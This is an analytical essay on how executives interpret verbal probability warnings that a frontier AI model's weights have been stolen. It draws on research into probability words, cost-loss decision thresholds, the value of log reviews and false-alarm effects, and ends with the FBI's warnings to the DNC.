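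One director could therefore read "It is possible that a state-linked actor copied the weights of Model X" and be unconcerned, while another assumes a 50 per cent chance. In the quiz, the median estimate was 40 per cent for each of "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen", and participants split almost evenly when they had to choose whether "could" or "might" was stronger. A sender who uses these words to mean only that theft can't be ruled out will probably lead many readers to think the chance is substantial.

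Individual readers are also unsure what probability a phrase stands for, apart from any disagreement with other readers. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which people gave the lowest and highest probability each phrase could stand for. The typical person's range was about 10 points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 points wide for "possible".

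In a 1988 study, 20 participants used 111 different phrases to describe the probabilities shown on 11 spinners, wheels with a coloured sector whose size shows the probability. Senders without a prescribed list of terms, such as many private security firms, are therefore likely to differ as much in the words they choose as readers do in how they interpret them.

"Likely" also changes its meaning when it describes an amount or a date. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) found that people call the most typical value "likely" even if its probability is low. Suppose that investigators estimate a 35 per cent chance that the copying took place on 12 September, and a lower chance for every other day. Many people would call 12 September "the likely date". If a security team took this to mean a chance above 50 per cent and read only that day's logs, it would have a 65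 per cent chance of missing the copying.

### Severe outcomes raise the number

*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) was an early test of whether the seriousness of an event affects how people read a probability word. Participants imagined that a doctor had described their chance of developing various conditions, and then said what number they thought the doctor had in mind. According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, the conditions included warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and the doctor used the same words, such as "slight chance", for each.

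Their answers depended on how serious and how common they thought the condition was. The two influences are hard to separate because grave illnesses tend to be rarer than trivial ones. A reader who knows that skin cancer is rarer than warts may give a lower number for that reason, which can hide any increase due to severity. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists Weber and Hilton's study and a 2011 study by Harris and Corner among those that held frequency constant. In these studies, people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences were worse. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor frequency explained.

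Losing a frontier model's weights could be among the worst things that happen to a developer, so the severity would probably lead an executive to read "likely" as a higher number. This is an inference, since the experiments concerned illnesses and other everyday risks. If it is right, a chief executive who reads "likely" as 85 per cent because the loss would be terrible, and then weighs the severity again when deciding what to do, counts the damage twice. The effect might be weaker for executives who think of distillation when they read "theft", or who assume that a stolen copy would soon be out of date.

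### Hedges that sound like tact

Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert proposed in 2006 that politeness partly explains the severity effect. A doctor who tells a patient that an illness will "possibly" follow may be unsure, or may be sure but trying to break the news gently. In their experiment, participants were more inclined to suspect tact when the predicted condition was serious, and those who suspected it thought the illness more probable. On this account, people are reasoning, often sensibly, about why someone would choose a mild word for bad news, rather than simply confusing severity with probability.

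Whether a reader should assume that a theft warning has been softened out of tact depends on the sender. An analyst who follows ICD 203 writes "likely" because the estimate falls in the range assigned to that word, however upsetting the news, so an executive who reads it as "almost certainly" is wrong. But an account manager at a cloud provider, who has no scale to follow and wants to keep the developer as a customer, might well write "there may have been some unusual access" about something the provider's engineers consider nearly certain. The executive would be right to suspect tact there and to ask for the engineers' own estimate.

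Some executives may instead suspect that agencies hedge, or raise alarms, to avoid blame if something goes wrong. They would read "likely" as "we want it on record that we told you" and assign it a lower number. Which reading an executive prefers probably depends on past dealings with the sender, though this too is an inference.

### What the reader already believes

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, studied how base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) affect readers' interpretations of such expressions. In their first experiment, professional weather forecasters read statements from a medical context. In the second, students read pairs of forecasts that were alike in content but concerned events with different prior probabilities, which a separate group had estimated. For example, a pair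 might describe frost as "likely" in January and "likely" in October.

Readers gave the same word a higher number when the event it described was more common. The effect was strong for neutral words such as "possible" and high words such as "usually", but much weaker for low words such as "rarely". Weather forecasters, who learn to attach set numbers to words in their work, still showed the effect when the subject was medicine. The students' numbers looked like an average of what the word meant to them and how common they thought the event was.

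Such averaging could change how a reader interprets a warning. In a hypothetical case, a chief executive normally reads "likely" as 75 per cent but believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone has stolen a particular developer's weights.

- If the two count equally, the result is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 10 = 42.5 per cent, so a warning that theft is more likely than not has become one that it probably didn't happen.
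- If the word counts three times as much as the belief, the result is 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 10, or about 59 per cent.

No case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights is publicly known, so most executives probably consider such a theft rare and would read "likely" as a lower number. Those who believe that foreign spies are already inside the big laboratories would read it as a higher one. The finding about low-probability words suggests that these beliefs would change the number less if the warning said "unlikely".

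Averaging in this way is usually a mistake, because the agency's analysts should already have allowed for how rare such thefts are. The developer may, however, know something that the agency doesn't, and the most tempting example is "we would have noticed". The strength of this objection depends on how good the developer's monitoring is. Suppose that the agency puts the probability of theft at 70 per cent without knowing what the developer's monitoring has shown, and that the monitoring has raised no alarm:

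| Chance that the monitoring would have caught a theft | Probability of theft after no alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 19% |

The middle row comes from 0.70 × 0.50 ÷ (0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30) = 0.54. An executive who dismisses the warning because "we would have noticed" is in effect using the bottom row, which assumes that monitoring would catch nine thefts in ten. That is a lot to assume against a skilled intruder. If the developer has never tested its monitoring against a realistic attempt to copy the weights, the executive has little basis for choosing any of the three rows.

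Numbers reduce these effects of context but don't remove them. In Windschitl and Weber's *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, participants read experts' numerical forecasts and then rated, on scales without numbers, how certain the events seemed. Their ratings still changed with the context. In some experiments, how typical an event seemed of its setting was enough to change the ratings, regardless of how frequent participants believed the event was.

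Memory for numbers can shift in the same way. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people used words to describe a numerical chance of catching malaria on a trip. When they later recalled the number, those who had imagined travelling to Calcutta remembered a higher one than those who had imagined Honolulu. A director who heard "60 per cent" in a briefing on espionage might therefore later recall a higher figure than one who heard it in a routine review of server faults.

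### "A chance" and "doubtful"

Two phrases can express the same probability but lead readers to focus on opposite outcomes. "There is a chance that somebody copied the weights" draws attention to the theft, while "it is doubtful that anybody copied the weights" draws attention to the reasons why there may have been none. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this the direction of a phrase. In one of their experiments, people were much more willing to recommend a new migraine treatment to a patient if there was "some possibility" that it would help than if this was "quite uncertain", although people give the two phrases similar percentages.

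Direction may therefore affect what an executive does without changing the number the executive would give if asked. The effect is easy to miss, because a company could confirm that everyone reads both versions of a warning as about 30 per cent even though one led to a search of the logs and the other to the case being closed. "Doubtful" and "unconfirmed" would tend to push the executive towards waiting, and "a chance" and "a possibility" towards investigating. The word "unconfirmed" on the board slide described earlier could cancel out much of the warning's effect, even for a director who still believes the theft is likely.

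Negative words also shift the numbers. In ICD 203, the bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are mirror images, so their midpoints add up to 100. In the human norms that Petridis and colleagues used, the averages for the two words add up to only 85. "Probable" and "improbable" add up to 84, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" to 93.

A reader might take "likely" to mean 70 per cent and "unlikely" to mean 15 per cent. Because these numbers don't add up to 100, this reader would infer a 70 per cent chance of theft from "somebody likely copied the weights" but an 85 per cent chance from "the weights are unlikely to be safe", although the scale treats the two statements alike. "Unlikely" can also reassure too much. If analysts put the chance of theft at 30 per cent and call it "unlikely", this reader will think it is 15 per cent.

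### Several readers in one room

Nobody appears to have measured how severity, tact, prior belief and direction combine in a warning about stolen weights, so any prediction about how a particular executive will read it is a guess. Disagreement among colleagues is easier to predict. A general counsel who fears the consequences and suspects that the agency is softening its message might read "likely" as 90 per cent, while a security chief who is proud of the company's monitoring might read it as 40. They would seem to be arguing about the evidence, which neither has seen, when they were partly arguing about what "likely" means. Having each person write down a number before the discussion would at least reveal that they read the word differently.

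None of these studies set out to recruit company executives. The NATO officers most closely resemble the readers of an intelligence warning, but there were only 23 of them. Kucharski's participants were mostly native English speakers, many had university degrees, and they had chosen to take a quiz about probability words. They might agree with each other more than a typical board would, because people who enjoy such quizzes have probably thought about the words before. Most of the other answers came from students and the public.

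Participants also faced no consequences for giving a careless number. An executive who may have to shut down part of the business would read more carefully and could call the sender, which should reduce some errors. But the executive would also feel more fear, more responsibility and a stronger wish for the warning to be false, and the experiments on severity suggest that such pressures can distort the number.

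Most of the survey questions presented single words, or single sentences about possible future events such as an invasion or an illness. A warning of weight theft is about something that has either already happened or not, and it comes with a sender's name, a date and perhaps a second sentence about confidence. Any of these differences could change how a reader interprets "likely", and we can't tell from the surveys by how much.

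Asking people for a number may create some of the precision that the surveys report. Wallsten and Budescu assumed that people keep a vague impression of a probability for as long as they can and narrow it down only when a task requires it. They wrote that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". An executive who reads "likely" may therefore have only a sense that the matter is serious, with no particular number in mind, until somebody asks whether to take the servers offline.

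## When an uncertain warning justifies action

An executive who reads that a theft is "likely" can decide whether a particular response is justified at that probability without deciding whether the theft happened. A response that takes little money or effort can be justified even if the warning is probably false. Weather forecasters and doctors use a simple formula for such choices, and it needs only one addition to cover stolen weights.

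### The action threshold

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, illustrated the weather forecasters' rule with someone who has organised an event for Saturday. The organiser can cancel at a cost C, or go ahead and suffer a larger loss L if the weather is bad. If the probability of bad weather is p, going ahead costs p × L on average, so the organiser should cancel if p is greater than C ÷ L. In Palmer and Richardson's example in *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so it is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10 per cent.

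Cancelling the event avoids the whole loss from bad weather. A developer can rarely avoid the whole loss from a theft, so the formula needs a third quantity, r, which is the share of the loss that a response averts if the warning is true. The costs are then:

| | Theft happened | No theft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer responds | C + (1 − r) × L | C |
| Developer does nothing | L | 0 |

Responding costs C + p × (1 − r) × L on average, and doing nothing costs p × L. Responding is cheaper if C is less than p × r × L, which means:

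p > C ÷ (r × L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Each response has its own, so the same warning can justify one response and not another.

C includes any delay to the companies' research as well as the money spent on protection. Better protection requires stricter access controls and limits on how staff handle sensitive research data, which Newsit noted could delay new models while the companies are racing each other. An emergency response could cause similar delays within days.

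L is harder to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That figure is a useful starting point, but the developer still has its own copy after a theft. It loses its lead over rivals, some of its customers and perhaps a government contract. That loss could be worth less than the development cost or several times more.

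### How much a response can still avert

If the weights have already been stolen, r is small. Changing every password in the company does not affect a copy on a foreign server, and RAND described whoever holds one as having a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse it. The developer can still keep the thief from returning for the next model or this model's supporting code, and can warn others about what the stolen model can do. These measures help but leave most of the loss in place.

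If the intruder is still inside, r can be much larger. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic partly because unusual bandwidth use can reveal a copy in progress and give the company time to block it. If sending the weights takes 18 days, as in the earlier example, a developer that cuts the connection on the fifth day stops almost three quarters of the transfer.

A warning that somebody "copied" the weights seems to put the developer in the first situation, but the intruder may have stayed to take something else. The value of r depends on whether the intruder stayed, which is unclear from the warning about Model X.

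### Three responses to "likely"

Suppose that the theft of Model X's weights would cost its developer $500 million, and that the company is considering three responses. All the figures are invented:

| Response | Cost (C) | Share averted (r) | Loss averted if the warning is true (r × L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset all credentials | $2 million | 10% | $50 million | 4% |
| Halt work and rebuild access to the weights | $60 million | 20% | $100 million | 60% |
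| Long shutdown | $150 million | 25% | $125 million | 120% |

For example, the threshold for the halt is 60 ÷ (0.20 × 500) = 0.60. The shares for the two expensive responses count only the loss they avert beyond what the reset averts. If the halt's 20 per cent included the reset's 10, halting would avert only another $50 million at a cost of $60 million, so it would not be worthwhile at any probability.

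The $2 million reset is worth its cost anywhere in the "likely" band. Even at 55 per cent, the bottom of the band, it averts an average loss of $27.5 million. If it averted only 10 per cent of the loss, the threshold would be 40 per cent, so a "likely" warning would still justify it. If it averts the whole loss, the threshold is 4 per cent, so even a "very unlikely" warning, which ICD 203 defines as 5 to 20 per cent, would justify it.

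The long shutdown is never worth its cost, because the probability of theft would have to reach 120 per cent to justify it. Even if the developer were certain of the theft, it would spend $150 million to avert $125 million in losses. Jewson and colleagues made the same point about their event, which nobody should cancel if cancelling costs more than the bad weather would.

A warning that theft is "likely" does not settle whether to halt work, because the term covers probabilities from 55 to 80 per cent and halting is worthwhile only above 60 per cent. On average, halting loses $5 million at 55 per cent and gains $20 million at 80 per cent. The developer can ask the sender whether its estimate is nearer the bottom or the top of the band, and the answer would be worth millions of dollars in this case.

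Finding out whether the intruder is still inside could be worth even more. Suppose that, if the theft happened, there is a 40 per cent chance that the intruder stayed. The halt averts 44 per cent of the loss if the intruder stayed and 4 per cent otherwise, which averages to the 20 per cent in the table (0.4 × 44 + 0.6 × 4). If the intruder is still there, the threshold falls to 60 ÷ (0.44 × 500), or about 27 per cent, so any "likely" theft justifies the halt. If the intruder has left, the threshold rises to 300 per cent, so even a certain theft does not justify it.

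The probability and the loss must refer to the same event. In the earlier example of a suspicious login, an intrusion was 70 per cent probable but a full copy only 14 per cent. An executive who compared 70 per cent with the threshold for the halt would order it, spending $60 million to avert an expected loss of $14 million. The reset would be worth its cost at either probability.

### What a log review is worth

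The two agencies that each put the probability of theft at 60 per cent, one on good evidence and one on thin evidence, are exactly at the threshold for the halt. Halting and carrying on cost the same on average, so neither choice has an advantage today. Now suppose that the developer can first review its logs for a week, at no cost and without any harm from the delay. It will halt work only if the result puts the probability above 60 per cent:

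| | Well-founded estimate | Thin estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logs point to theft | 65%: halt, gaining 0.65 × 100 − 60 = $5 million | 95%: halt, gaining 0.95 × 100 − 60 = $35 million |
| Logs point away from it | 55%: carry on, gaining nothing | 25%: carry on, gaining nothing |
| Average gain from the review | $2.5 million | $17.5 million |

The two results are equally probable, so the average gain is half the gain in the first row, which is also the most the developer should pay for the review. A forensic firm that charged $5 million would be worth hiring when the estimate is thin but not when it is well-founded.

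Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a final test for tuberculosis is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In its example of HIV-positive patients in Uganda, a negative result on the Xpert test would bring one patient's probability below the threshold, and the doctor would withhold treatment. Another patient is so likely to have the disease that the probability would stay above the threshold even after a negative result, so the doctor should treat without testing.

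*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* builds on work by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who expressed this as two further thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The same calculation works for the logs. A free review can change the decision about the halt for any starting probability between about 11 and 87 per cent if the logs separate theft from no theft as sharply as the thin estimate implies. That range includes the whole "likely" band. It narrows to about 55 to 65 per cent if the logs separate the two as poorly as the well-founded estimate implies.

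A log review would not change the decision on either of the other two responses, because no result in either column takes the probability below 4 per cent or above 120 per cent. The developer should therefore reset its credentials before reviewing the logs.

Low confidence is therefore a reason to investigate rather than wait. An executive who sets a warning aside until the agency becomes more confident gives up the $17.5 million, because the agency may never see the logs that would settle the question. The developer has to decide based on the existing 60 per cent estimate only if the logs no longer exist and nobody expects other evidence.

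### When waiting helps the intruder

Jewson and colleagues extended their model to an organiser who can cancel on Thursday or wait for Friday's forecast, when cancelling costs more. If the organiser waits, Friday's forecast may be bad enough that they cancel at the higher fee, or it may be good enough to go ahead and the weather may turn out bad anyway. The organiser should cancel on Thursday if that day's fee is lower than the expected cost of waiting. Calculating the expected cost requires Thursday's forecast and an estimate of how much it might change by Friday. In a test on artificial temperature forecasts, this method led to better decisions than three simpler methods.

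For a developer with an intruder on its network, delay mainly reduces r, the share of the loss that a halt would avert. Suppose r is 20 per cent today but only 15 per cent after a week's log review, because the intruder keeps working in the meantime. The threshold after the review is then 60 ÷ (0.15 × 500), or 80 per cent. The well-founded estimate can rise only to 65 per cent, so the review is worthless in that case. The thin estimate has an even chance of rising to 95 per cent, where halting gains 0.95 × 75 − 60, or about $11 million. The review is then worth $5.6 million instead of $17.5 million.

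Waiting can also be worse than acting at once. If an estimate based on thin evidence started at 70 per cent and the logs could move it to 95 or 45 per cent, halting work immediately would gain $10 million on average. Waiting for the logs would gain an average of $17.5 million if nothing got worse in the meantime, but only $5.6 million if r fell to 15 per cent. In the latter case, the developer should halt work today, even though better evidence is a week away.

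The search for Osama bin Laden went through both stages. In autumn 2010, President Obama asked officials to look for other ways of learning who lived in the Abbottabad compound. By the following spring they had run out of options, and every delay raised the chance that the occupants would notice the surveillance or move away. Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that the prospect of learning more was the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed, and that this change was decisive.

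During the review, a developer can reset credentials on the first day, tighten the limits on outgoing traffic and put off the $60 million decision until it has the logs. The reset might alert the intruder, so the security team has to judge whether that would end the copying or speed it up.

### The loss to everyone else

So far L has covered only the developer's own loss, but stolen weights would also harm other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to deploy their models safely. The security assessments behind the December report on OpenAI and Anthropic warned of "potentially catastrophic misuse", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

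If the loss to everyone, including the developer, is ten times the developer's own, L becomes $5 billion and every threshold falls to a tenth:

| Response | Threshold for the developer | Threshold for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Reset all credentials | 4% | 0.4% |
| Halt work and rebuild access to the weights | 60% | 6% |
| Long shutdown | 120% | 12% |

If the probability of theft is between 6 and 60 per cent, the public would want the developer to halt work, but the developer would lose money by doing so. The long shutdown is never worthwhile for the developer alone. When losses to the public are counted, it becomes worthwhile even for a "very unlikely" theft, if the probability is in the upper part of that band. The developer's executives could therefore follow the rule and still make the wrong choice for everyone else.

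At a probability of 30 per cent, for example, the halt would prevent $300 million of losses on average, of which $30 million would be the developer's. The halt would cost the developer $60 million, twice what it would save. The developer would break even on average if the government paid half that cost, or if a law made the developer liable for enough of the damage to others.

The factor of ten is invented, and so is the assumption that a response averts the same share of the public's loss as of the developer's. If customers depend on the developer's service and a long shutdown costs everyone together $300 million, the public's threshold for a shutdown is 24 per cent rather than 12. The public's threshold remains lower than the developer's as long as outsiders bear a larger share of the loss than of the cost.

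### Objections to the rule

A board can apply the rule without putting a price on the loss of a frontier model, which many executives would say is impossible. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a recent paper on forecasting extreme rain, notes that costs and losses matter in the forecasters' model only through their ratio, so its calculations set L to 1. A board that can't say what a theft would cost may still be able to say whether it would be more than eight times as bad as the halt.

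The board can also use the formula to work out how large the loss would have to be to justify acting. If the theft is 80 per cent probable, the halt is worth its cost if the loss would exceed $375 million (60 ÷ (0.80 × 0.20)). At 55 per cent, the threshold rises to about $545 million. For any "likely" theft, then, the halt is justified if the board is sure the loss would be more than $545 million, and not justified if it is sure the loss would be less than $375 million. The board needs a better estimate only if its guess falls between those figures. The reset is worth its cost anywhere in the "likely" band if the loss would be at least about $36 million.

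Doctors face the same difficulty with harms that have no market price, and usually weigh them by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with chemotherapy, for which they want to be almost certain. Executives can weigh their own mistakes in a similar way. A needless halt costs $60 million, and failing to halt after a real theft costs a net $40 million, so a threshold of 60 per cent implies that the first mistake is one and a half times as bad as the second. If the directors think that a missed theft would be far worse than a needless halt, their threshold should be well under 50 per cent, even though the dollar figures give 60.

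Uncertain odds don't make a theft less probable, as the example of the two urns showed. Executives may still dislike ambiguous odds and refuse to spend $60 million on an estimate that its own authors call weakly founded, but Friedman and Zeckhauser note that most decision theorists consider this dislike a mistake. Executives can reasonably worry that the estimate might change, but the value of the log review already accounts for that.

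A better reason to distrust estimates is that they err in a known direction. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, although two minutes of training improved their performance significantly. If only 55 per cent of the thefts that a sender rates at 70 per cent turn out to be real, the developer should use 55 per cent, and the halt is no longer justified. The reset is still justified after any plausible correction. The size of the correction is uncertain because an agency's reviewed judgment may be better than one official's answer.

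The rule also assumes that the developer cares only about its average loss. Laugesen (2023), writing about river forecasts, criticised the usual measure of a forecast's value for assuming yes-or-no decisions and users indifferent to risk. A $500 million loss could bankrupt a small developer, so it has reason to act at a probability below 60 per cent. But if the $400 million loss that remains after the halt would also bankrupt it, the owners gain nothing from the halt, and their threshold moves even further from the public's.

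The most serious objection is that anyone can choose the numbers to fit a preferred answer. Medicine offers little comfort here. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the treatment threshold varies with the subjective weight that clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits, and there is no consensus on how to determine it. The halt is very sensitive to r, which is a guess:

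| Share of the loss that the halt averts | Threshold | A "likely" theft justifies the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | Never, except at break-even at the very top of the band |
| 20% | 60% | Above 60% |
| 25% | 48% | Always |

An executive who wants to keep working can argue for 15 per cent, a security chief who wants to rebuild the access system can argue for 25, and both figures would look reasonable.

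The developer can limit this by estimating C, r and L for each response before any warning arrives, when nobody knows which decision the estimates will support. It can also record a range for each and check whether the decision changes within it. Here, under almost any assumptions, the reset is justified and the long shutdown isn't, so only one decision depends on judgment. Executives who decide without the formula also have to guess how much a halt would help, but their colleagues can't see the guess. If it is written down, somebody can ask why r was 20 per cent in January and 15 per cent on the day after the warning.

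## Whether wording changes what companies do

An executive who knows how probable a theft must be to justify a response still has to estimate its probability, usually from the sender's words, so different wording could lead to a different decision. Researchers have tested this on military officers and students, but apparently not on company executives. Records of real intrusions show how organisations responded, but not how they would have responded to a better-worded warning.

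### Words or numbers before a hostage rescue

Some analysts object to numbers because "65 per cent" looks more scientific than "likely" and might make decision-makers too ready to act on thin evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this objection by surveying 407 national security officials studying at the National War College and Air University, and another 1,458 people through Mechanical Turk. About three in five of the officials were active-duty American officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels or their naval equivalents, and the rest were civilian officials and foreign officers.

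The War College officials and the online participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each scenario had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see probabilities as either words or numbers, and matched the two using a scale of seven equal bands. "Even chance" became 50 per cent, "likely" 65 and "very likely" 80. In the neutral hostage scenario, analysts thought it "likely" that the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers at a compound in Syria, and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. They also saw an "even chance" that American soldiers would be hurt. The Air University officers read only this scenario.

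Participants then rated their support for the action, and for waiting until they had more information, on seven-point scales. The table shows how much numbers changed their support for acting:

| Group | All scenarios | Neutral hostage scenario |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials | −0.10 (not statistically significant) | −0.92 |
| Air University officers | not tested | −0.81 |
| Online participants | −0.45 | −0.98 |

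Numbers did not consistently make anyone more willing to act, so the objection failed. Among the Air University officers, numbers lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. The officers who read numbers still leaned towards the raid on average, since 4.52 is above the scale's midpoint of 4.

The War College result is weaker, with a clear difference in only one of nine scenario versions. That difference is unlikely to be luck, because the same scenario produced almost the same drop in the other two groups, though nine comparisons alone would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The effect of numbers seems to be real and to depend heavily on the situation.

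Friedman and colleagues left open whether the numbers made people consider the risks more carefully or whether people were reluctant to act on numerical judgments. A simpler explanation is that the numbers were lower than the probabilities people took the words to mean. The typical participant in Kucharski's quiz read "likely" as 75 per cent and "highly likely" as 90. Someone who reads the hostage scenario that way puts the chance of a successful rescue at about 68 per cent (0.75 × 0.90), but the survey's numbers give 52 per cent (0.65 × 0.80), which would make a raid less appealing.

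These explanations predict opposite effects in a warning of weight theft, because a hostage raid is a gamble, while a developer that halts work after a warning is taking a precaution. If numbers make people more careful, executives who read "65 per cent" instead of "likely" should be more willing to halt work, but if numbers only correct an inflated reading of the word, they should be less willing. The experiment can't show which would happen. Its finding that numbers made people more willing to gather information is more likely to apply here, since a log review is useful in either case.

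People also did worse at estimating probabilities when they had to give numbers. In a second experiment, the War College officials and 1,561 online participants estimated the probability of 35 statements about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who had to answer in percentages scored worse than those who chose from seven phrases, by 14 per cent among the officials and 11 per cent online. The gaps shrank to 6 and 4 per cent when the researchers converted the phrases into numbers a different way.

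This happened mainly because people chose extreme values more often when they could write any number. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the lost accuracy, and the better half showed no significant difference. A developer that presses a sender for a percentage may therefore get one that is too close to 0 or 100, particularly from a junior employee of a small security firm who has never had feedback on earlier estimates.

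### A probability beside the advice

False alarms could make people ignore the next warning, even a well-worded one. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* with students playing the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night the students chose between salting the roads for $1,000 and risking a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. On average, salting saved money when the chance of frost was above 20 per cent.

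LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, described the experiment in more detail. Of 388 participants, 354 remained after he excluded those who gave implausible temperature estimates or salted every night. Most of them received advice from a computer program on whether to salt on each of 60 nights. The researchers varied the chance of frost at which the program began to recommend salt, which also changed the number of false alarms. Only some participants saw the chance of frost beside the advice.

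| Program recommends salt from | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms among them | Cost per night, advice alone | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 56 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are averages that count each night's risk of a penalty, whether or not the roads froze. A comparison group that saw only the temperature forecast averaged $1,084, and the best possible strategy would have cost $920. When the program used the correct threshold of 20 per cent, advice alone closed about a fifth of the gap between those figures, and advice with a probability closed more than half. Participants who saw the probability also followed the advice more often.

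Cutting false alarms helped much less. When the advice did not include the probability, raising the program's threshold from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly improve decisions, trust or willingness to follow the advice. There was a cry-wolf effect when the program recommended salt too readily. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), participants followed the advice less when it produced 38 false alarms instead of 29. The researchers called false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

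Participants at the 40 per cent setting got the fewest false alarms and tended to trust the program most, but they followed its advice less than those at the 20 and 30 per cent settings. This makes sense, because the program advised against salting on many nights when the risk was well above 20 per cent. Similarly, an agency that warns developers only when it is almost sure of a theft could earn trust in its warnings, but developers could not assume they were safe when it issued none.

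Both groups in the experiment received the same plain recommendation, and one group also got information that the recommendation left out. The advice was the same for a 21 per cent chance of frost as for a 51 per cent chance, much as "likely" covers both 56 and 79 per cent. The result supports giving the reader a probability, but because the experiment did not compare words with numbers, it can't show that "65 per cent" works better than "likely (55–80 per cent)".

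False alarms were also much more common in the experiment than they should be among an agency's "likely" warnings, 20 to 45 per cent of which would be wrong if the agency used the term accurately. Even so, participants who ignored the advice because it was usually wrong would have lost money, since a missed frost cost five times as much as salting for a night. Some false alarms are to be expected even from accurate warnings, so one is not enough for a developer to conclude that the sender is unreliable.

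Students who practise 60 times and see the weather after each decision get repetition and feedback that executives lack. A developer might receive one serious warning in several years and never find out whether it was correct, so it can't learn from experience how often a particular sender's "likely" warnings are right.

### Security chiefs and their boards

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied the likelihood wording in a warning and measured what security chiefs or company directors did. The closest recent work, *Fifty Shades of Orange* (Barre, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), reports interviews with 11 security chiefs, seven from the Netherlands, three from Belgium and one from Britain. The researchers plan an experiment on how boards respond to amber ratings.

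All 11 reported cyber risk to the board mainly through red, amber and green ratings. Ten said they had seen directors avoid or undervalue options because information was incomplete or conflicting. One said the board postponed discussion of amber risks "time after time", and another said directors disliked grey areas and wanted yes-or-no answers. A warning that a theft is "likely", with moderate confidence, is such a grey area. If the security chief rates it amber, the board may postpone discussing it.

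Boards could also overreact. After the discovery of Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used software, one board was ready to stop all new technology projects. When ransomware hit a similar organisation, another concluded an attack was "just a matter of time". Barre and colleagues think directors react more strongly to threats that feel close. If so, news of a theft at a rival laboratory might affect a developer's board more than a change from "likely" to "very likely" in a warning it received.

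These interviews give only the security chiefs' view of their boards. The interviewers also described each bias before asking about it, which makes it easier to recall examples of it. The study is good evidence that security chiefs find it hard to get ambiguous risks onto the agenda, but it can't show how often boards make the wrong decision as a result.

### The FBI's calls to the Democratic National Committee

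FBI agents tried to warn the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2015 and 2016 that hackers were targeting it. The call reached a tech-support contractor. According to *DNC Ignored FBI Warnings Regarding Russian Cyber Attack*, the conservative Washington Free Beacon's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, he searched the system logs briefly and did little more, although the FBI kept calling for several weeks. He wrote in an internal memo that he could not tell whether the call was genuine or a prank. The DNC's technology director knew about the calls but was busy with a dispute involving Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign. The hackers had access to the network for nearly seven months.

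The contractor doubted that the caller was really an FBI agent. A better likelihood term would not have helped with that, because "almost certain" from an impostor is no more credible than "possible". But the contractor's doubt was a poor reason to do so little, even if he thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the caller was genuine. Phoning an FBI office to ask would have taken a few minutes, and searching the logs perhaps a few days, which is very little effort compared with the harm of losing the party's emails in an election year.

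It is unclear how much the FBI gave him to work with. EPIC (2017), an American privacy group, sued to obtain the FBI's procedures, under which its Cyber Division is supposed to "notify and disseminate meaningful information to victims". EPIC urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to examine whether the bureau had followed them. The DNC's response to the warnings is blacked out in the Senate Intelligence Committee's published report, according to Nextgov's *Obama team couldn't cope with Russian election meddling, report says* (2020). The best public account of how the DNC understood the calls therefore comes from journalists and the contractor's memo.

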